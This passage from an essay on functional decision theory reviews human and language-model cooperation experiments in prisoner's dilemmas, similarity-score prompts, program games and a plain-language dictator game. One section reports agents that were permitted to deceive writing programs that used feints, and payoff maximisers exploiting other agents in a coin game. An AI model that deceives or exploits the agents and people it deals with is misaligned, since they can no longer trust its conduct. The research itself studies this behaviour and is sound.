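They measured accuracy with an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator with the odds that she predicts it from a defector. The ratio is 1 when her predictions are no better than chance. If she expects cooperation from 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors, the odds are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so the ratio is 2.25. Across all six studies, the ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

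An odds ratio doesn't determine the sensitivity of the predictions, but it does limit it. However often players predict cooperation overall, the gap between their predictions for cooperators and for defectors can't exceed (√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1), where OR is the odds ratio. The table compares this limit with the sensitivity that would make cooperation worthwhile:

| Study | Players | Conversation | Payoffs T, R, P, S | Odds ratio | Highest possible sensitivity | Sensitivity needed |
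|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 10 minutes, pairs | 40, 24, 8, −8 | 2.58 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Sparks, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.90 | None | 0.5 |
| Sparks, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 4, 2.25, 1.5, 0 | 2.19 | 0.19 | At least 0.67 |
| Sparks, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4, 2.25, 1.5, 0 | 4.00 | 0.33 | At least 0.67 |
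| All six studies | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | Various | 2.19 | 0.19 | At least 0.5 |

The students could predict each other, but not nearly well enough to justify cooperating at these payoffs. The upper end of the combined confidence interval for sensitivity is only 0.31. If errors were symmetric, the combined result would correspond to an accuracy of about 60%, while the running example requires 75%. The shortfall is probably larger, because a partner who expects cooperation may still defect. However, a sensitivity of 0.19 would be enough if the benefit were more than about five times the cost.

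In study 1, players who already knew each other predicted correctly 70% of the time, below the chance accuracy of 74.5%. Chance accuracy was high because most players cooperated, so always predicting cooperation would often be right. In Brosig's study, players who knew each other made no mistakes, but there were very few of them.

We can learn little about FDT from these studies, because they don't show whether players followed their partners' reasoning or only noticed a friendly manner. Players could also influence the choices they predict. If Bill cooperates with people who seem to like him, Rose can predict his choice from how warmly she has treated him.

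The games may not have been truly one-shot either. Sparks and colleagues point out that students at the same university might expect to meet again, whatever the experimenter promises. In study 3, which had the most accurate predictions, players also learned each other's choices afterwards.

### Expecting others to choose alike

People can also cooperate because they expect others to do as they do, an expectation psychologists call *social projection*. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators generally expect more cooperation from others than defectors do. This pattern would appear if players took their own choice as evidence about other people's, but also if they first guessed what the other player would do and then cooperated only with someone they trusted.

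A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky helps to separate these explanations. In some games, players learned the other player's choice before making their own. Only 3% cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

The result fits projection better than a wish to return favours, which should have made players cooperate most often when they knew that the other had cooperated. A player who doesn't know the other's choice can treat her own as evidence of it, but once she knows, her choice is no longer useful as evidence. EDT gives the same advice. FDT may give it too, because the other player chose without this information and so faced a different decision. But Shafir and Tversky thought that many people don't work through the consequences of each possibility while they are uncertain. The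 experiment can't show that people were estimating a correlation, let alone considering what it depended on.

Fischer and Savranevski's threshold formula can also serve as a theory of how people actually choose. It is hard to test because similarity also makes people kinder. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. A shared birthday is no evidence of how a stranger reasons, so an experiment that makes players feel similar may raise cooperation without changing what they expect each other to do.

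### What language models do without a signal

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which praises cooperation. A model that cooperates may therefore be repeating a habit. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several models over many rounds, either with a fixed partner or with shuffled ones. These were some of the rates of cooperation:

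| Player | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed, as expected if they cooperated partly to encourage cooperation later. Qwen cooperated in every round whether or not its partners changed, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, even though it had less to gain from doing so. Neither model's pattern looks like reasoning about whether a partner's choice depends on one's own.

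By contrast, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. So if these models cooperate when an experiment gives them a reason to, a general habit of cooperating is an unlikely explanation.

### A score for similarity

In August 2026 Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on the running example's payoffs. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it, as a score from 0% to 100%, how similarly the other agent reasoned and reached conclusions when facing the same problem. Each model was told that the other agent was also trying to maximise its own points and could see the same information. They collected ten answers from each model at each score.

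| Model | Response as the score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moves gradually from defecting to cooperating |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also moves from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
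| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models cooperated fully at 100% similarity, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. That range roughly fits the threshold of 50% or 75%, depending on what a model assumes the other agent does when it doesn't match.

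A model can accept that the other agent reasons as it does and still defect, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In one answer at 80%, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. At 100%, it argued that defection is the dominant choice, that an identical reasoner would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini argued the same way. A causal decision theorist would agree with every step, while an FDT agent would first ask which shared conclusion was best.

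### Calculation, wording or habit

The best evidence that some models were calculating comes from changes in the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues multiplied every payoff by 3 or 10, the models behaved much as before, as the threshold rule requires. When the researchers raised the benefit from 2 to 5 or 10 and kept the cost at 1, the required score fell from 50% to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully at scores of only 10% to 30%. A model that cooperated just because the word "similar" sounded friendly would have no obvious reason to respond this way.

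The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to check it for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for the model's own payoff was important at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers. This makes kindness an unlikely explanation, although the reasoning a model writes may not be what produces its answer. Gemini behaved much the same when asked to decide without written reasoning. With high reasoning effort, it switched abruptly at 50%.

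Some models did less well in other controls. The researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the score, so that 80% similar became 20% different, which conveys the same information. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, but Claude now always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so merely mentioning similarity had some effect on them.

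In one control, the scores carried no information about how the other agent would choose. The prompt said that the score came from comparing two random sequences of die rolls or coin tosses, one assigned to each agent. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as noise, but when the sequences matched perfectly, one of them cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.

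The models also had trouble in a three-player public goods game. Each player decides whether to contribute one unit to a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.5, plus another 0.5 for each other player who contributes. If the score for each of the others is s, contributing raises a player's expected payoff by 2 × 0.5s − 0.5, or s − 0.5, so the threshold is again 50%. Gemini cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated.

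Kundu and colleagues suggest that adding a third player discourages the models from contributing because two others who are each 50% similar will both match their choice only a quarter of the time. That reasoning would be a mistake in this game, where one extra contributor still helps. DeepSeek and Gemma had done well with two players, so they may have been using a rule that works in the prisoner's dilemma but that they couldn't generalize.

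Another source of confusion is that a model told it faces a copy of itself might cooperate out of something like loyalty. FDT requires distinguishing this from cooperation based on expected shared reasoning. A 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln varied whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. According to Kundu and colleagues, it found that cooperation follows expected shared reasoning and not shared identity.

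None of this shows that the models follow FDT rather than EDT. Both theories recommend cooperating with an agent who is likely to reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, and the prompt strongly implies that the score measures this likelihood. To separate the theories, an experimenter would need a correlation that doesn't depend on the models' reasoning, as when Rose relies on nationality. The random scores don't provide one because they aren't correlated with the other agent's choice. Kundu and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as evidential. They also cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models tended to be more favourable to EDT.

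### Where the score comes from

A real agent would need some way to obtain its score. Kundu and colleagues had five of the models answer 150 questions from each of four tests, and usually used the proportion of questions that two models answered identically as their score. In a second version, each model read another model's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the two models were, without seeing its own answers. The pairs then played the running example, seeing only the score.

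With these payoffs, each act of cooperation adds 1 to the two players' combined total, so the average payoff is 1 plus the rate of cooperation:

| Questions used | Average payoff, similarity measured from answers | Average payoff, similarity judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |

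On the expert questions, the models gave such different answers that they almost always defected. When they judged similarity themselves, they rated each other as highly similar and cooperated 62% of the time. Reading another model's explanations seems to have raised their ratings, which fell when they saw only its answers.

Two models that overestimate their similarity may both benefit, since each then cooperates. But the overestimate doesn't make one model's choice depend on the other's. GPT-5.4 mini ignores the score, so a model that cooperates with it because of a high score gets 0, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3. A high rate of identical answers doesn't guarantee dependence either. Two models may agree on thousands of moral questions because most of the questions have obvious answers, and still treat the prisoner's dilemma differently.

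Similarity can also be linked to cooperation when nobody mentions it. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied 276 pairs of language models in eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more, even after the researchers accounted for differences in performance. These pairs also produced less novel and less creative work. The correlation doesn't necessarily mean that any model was reasoning about its partner, because two models with the same cooperative habits would tend to have similar internal representations and would also cooperate with each other.

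### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, offers a theory of why a predictive model might come to cooperate with something like itself. In ordinary game theory, an agent predicts the rest of the world and chooses its own action separately. In this theory, the agent also predicts its own actions, because it is uncertain about the algorithm that produces them. If it thinks another agent may run a similar algorithm, its own decision is evidence about what the other will do.

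The theory replaces the Nash equilibrium with an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does best given beliefs that may link the two choices. Suppose two agents are perfectly similar, and each believes that they will both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with a very small probability ε. Each is then certain that, whichever choice it makes, the other makes the same one. In the running example, this makes cooperating worth 2 and defecting worth 1, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium.

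The small probability of defection lets the embedded agent calculate the probability that the other player cooperates *given that the agent itself defects*. If the agent were certain to cooperate, this calculation would divide by zero. FDT has a similar difficulty with outputs that a procedure provably doesn't produce.

The theory also gives conditions under which agents reach such an equilibrium by learning. In the example where they converge to mutual cooperation, both have the same prior beliefs. Two agents that started with different beliefs about how similar they were might not converge to cooperation. Because the agents treat their own choices as evidence, their reasoning is much closer to EDT than to FDT.

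The same research group applied the theory to AI models in August 2026. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) consistently converge to stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. Their explanation is that an agent infers from behaviour whether its partner is similar, then treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will too.

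According to Kundu and colleagues, some agents were given a complete history of their own earlier games with their partner as evidence of similarity, while others saw how they and their partner had each played against the same scripted opponents. The second kind of evidence is a better test of whether similarity leads agents to cooperate. An agent that sees how its partner has treated it might cooperate out of gratitude or a habit of returning favours. Showing it games against third parties instead rules out that explanation, though those games may still reveal that the partner is generally cooperative.

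### Reading the other player's program

Language models can also read and write programs, so researchers can try out program games in practice. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether twelve models could predict what a program would do from its code. The test used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each one, a model had to say whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator.

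The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 87.6% of the programs. Since a name like "Tit for Tat" reveals a program's strategy, the researchers also removed the comments and replaced the programs' names, and o4-mini scored 88.0%. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still scored 84.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 82.6% and 84.2% on the three versions. The models were therefore following the programs' logic rather than just recognising labels, though all of them did worse on programs that involved chance.

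This study used the same payoffs as Hofstadter's game, where the threshold for a single round is 71.4%. The best models exceeded that threshold, but their task was easier than the one a conditional cooperator faces. She needs to know how the other program will treat *her*, which may depend on her own code. The test could also mislabel a good partner such as PrudentBot, which would count as uncooperative because it defects against unconditional cooperators, even though it cooperates with FairBot.

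Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents, all running the model Kimi K2, write programs that played each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, and each program could read its opponent's code. After each match, the agents saw each other's programs and the results and wrote new programs, until each agent had written ten. The researchers gave the agents one of three objectives: to maximise their payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to maximise it using deception where that would help.

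The programs did most of their code reading at the start. Later programs relied more on earlier play, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit for tat. Because the players met repeatedly, ordinary reciprocity was enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and the agents had little need for anything like FairBot.

The wording of the objective strongly affected how the agents behaved. Only those with permission to deceive used feints much, while those told to avoid exploitation mostly wrote defensive programs. The researchers also worked out what would happen if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players moved around a grid to collect coins and could take coins that belonged to the other, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.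 We can't tell from any cooperation in these experiments whether Kimi K2 reasons about dependence, because the prompts had already told some agents how to treat others and the repeated rounds gave all of them a causal reason to cooperate.

### Strategies in plain language

In a game from August 2026 (Glass, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*), players submit, instead of programs, written statements of how they will behave. One player, the dictator, can share 60 units equally or take them all, and the other player has no say. Before she decides, the dictator can read the other player's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and determines what the dictator's strategy requires.

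The recipient makes no decision, but each pair plays twice and swaps roles, so the two rounds together form a prisoner's dilemma. A player values v units at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the last. Sharing costs the dictator ln 61 − ln 31, or 0.68, and gives the recipient ln 31, or 3.43. The payoffs T, R, P and S for the two rounds are therefore 7.54, 6.87, 4.11 and 3.43. The required sensitivity is just under 0.2, much lower than in the running example. At their estimated best, the students' predictions of each other would fall only slightly short of it.

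Glass ran a tournament between nine strategies, each of which also played against its own copy. The decisions he reports give these results:

| Strategy | Shares with | Receives from | Average payoff per pair of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror: share if the other would share with me | 8 | 8 | 6.56 |
| Cooperation coalition: share with cooperators who aren't too generous | 3 | 7 | 6.56 |
| Chivalry: treat others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 6.41 |
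| Conditional cooperator: share with those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 6.26 |
| Anti-exploiter: share with strategies that seem kind | 8 | 7 | 6.18 |
| Universalizability: share with strategies whose copies would cooperate | 8 | 7 | 6.18 |
| Intelligence: share with strategies that respond to the recipient | 7 | 6 | 5.87 |
| Generous: always share | 9 | 5 | 5.34 |
| Selfish: always take | 0 | 1 | 4.49 |

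Selfish did worst because only Generous shared with it. A strategy gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so persuading others that it deserves a share helps it more than keeping its own. For the same reason, a strategy that others misread as hostile can lose a lot.

Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because they help defectors. Chivalry protects them by taking from anyone who would exploit them, including the coalition. Its policy resembles that of Soares's opponents who punish people for defecting against rocks. Glass calculates that exploiting unconditional cooperators is worthwhile only if there are more than about five of them for every protector.

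Claude Opus 4.6 had no points to win as adjudicator, so its decisions don't show a motive to cooperate, but its reading of the strategies may have affected the outcome. When Mirror meets its own copy, its text allows either both to share or both to take. FairBot cooperates with its copy because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that they will cooperate. Nothing comparable settles the result for Mirror, so the adjudicator had to choose, and it chose sharing. That choice may reflect how people normally understand such a promise, or a learned preference for the friendlier reading. To check whether the choice of adjudicator mattered, Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same strategies, though three models trained on similar writing could share the same preference.

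### Choosing for a whole group

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes an early direct competition between agents that followed FDT, CDT and EDT. Topper reported that FDT did well, including on classical problems from game theory. He treated each theory as a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same answer to the same problem, and assumed that the problem description includes all the relevant information about the other players. This assumption helps FDT a great deal, because outside a simulation an FDT agent has to find out who reasons as it does. The experiments with similarity scores suggest that even capable models can be badly wrong about this.

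The answer can change which choice is best in Glass's game. Suppose everyone has submitted Generous, and Bill is thinking of switching to Selfish. If he assumes that only his own choice will change, he expects his payoff to rise from 6.87 to 7.54, so Selfish is his best response. If everyone reasons this way and switches, they each get 4.11. But suppose a fraction r of the people he might meet will make the same choice as him for the same reasons, while the rest stay generous. Switching then gets him 7.54 − 3.43r on average, which is less than 6.87 if r is above about 0.2.

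If everyone else has submitted Mirror instead, Bill doesn't need to consider the group. He gets 6.87 if he submits Mirror too and 4.11 if he submits Selfish, so a CDT agent would also choose Mirror. Glass counts sharing with one's own copy as the minimal form of FDT-style reasoning, and eight of his nine strategies do it. But they are rewarded in the tournament mostly because other players can read what they will do and respond.
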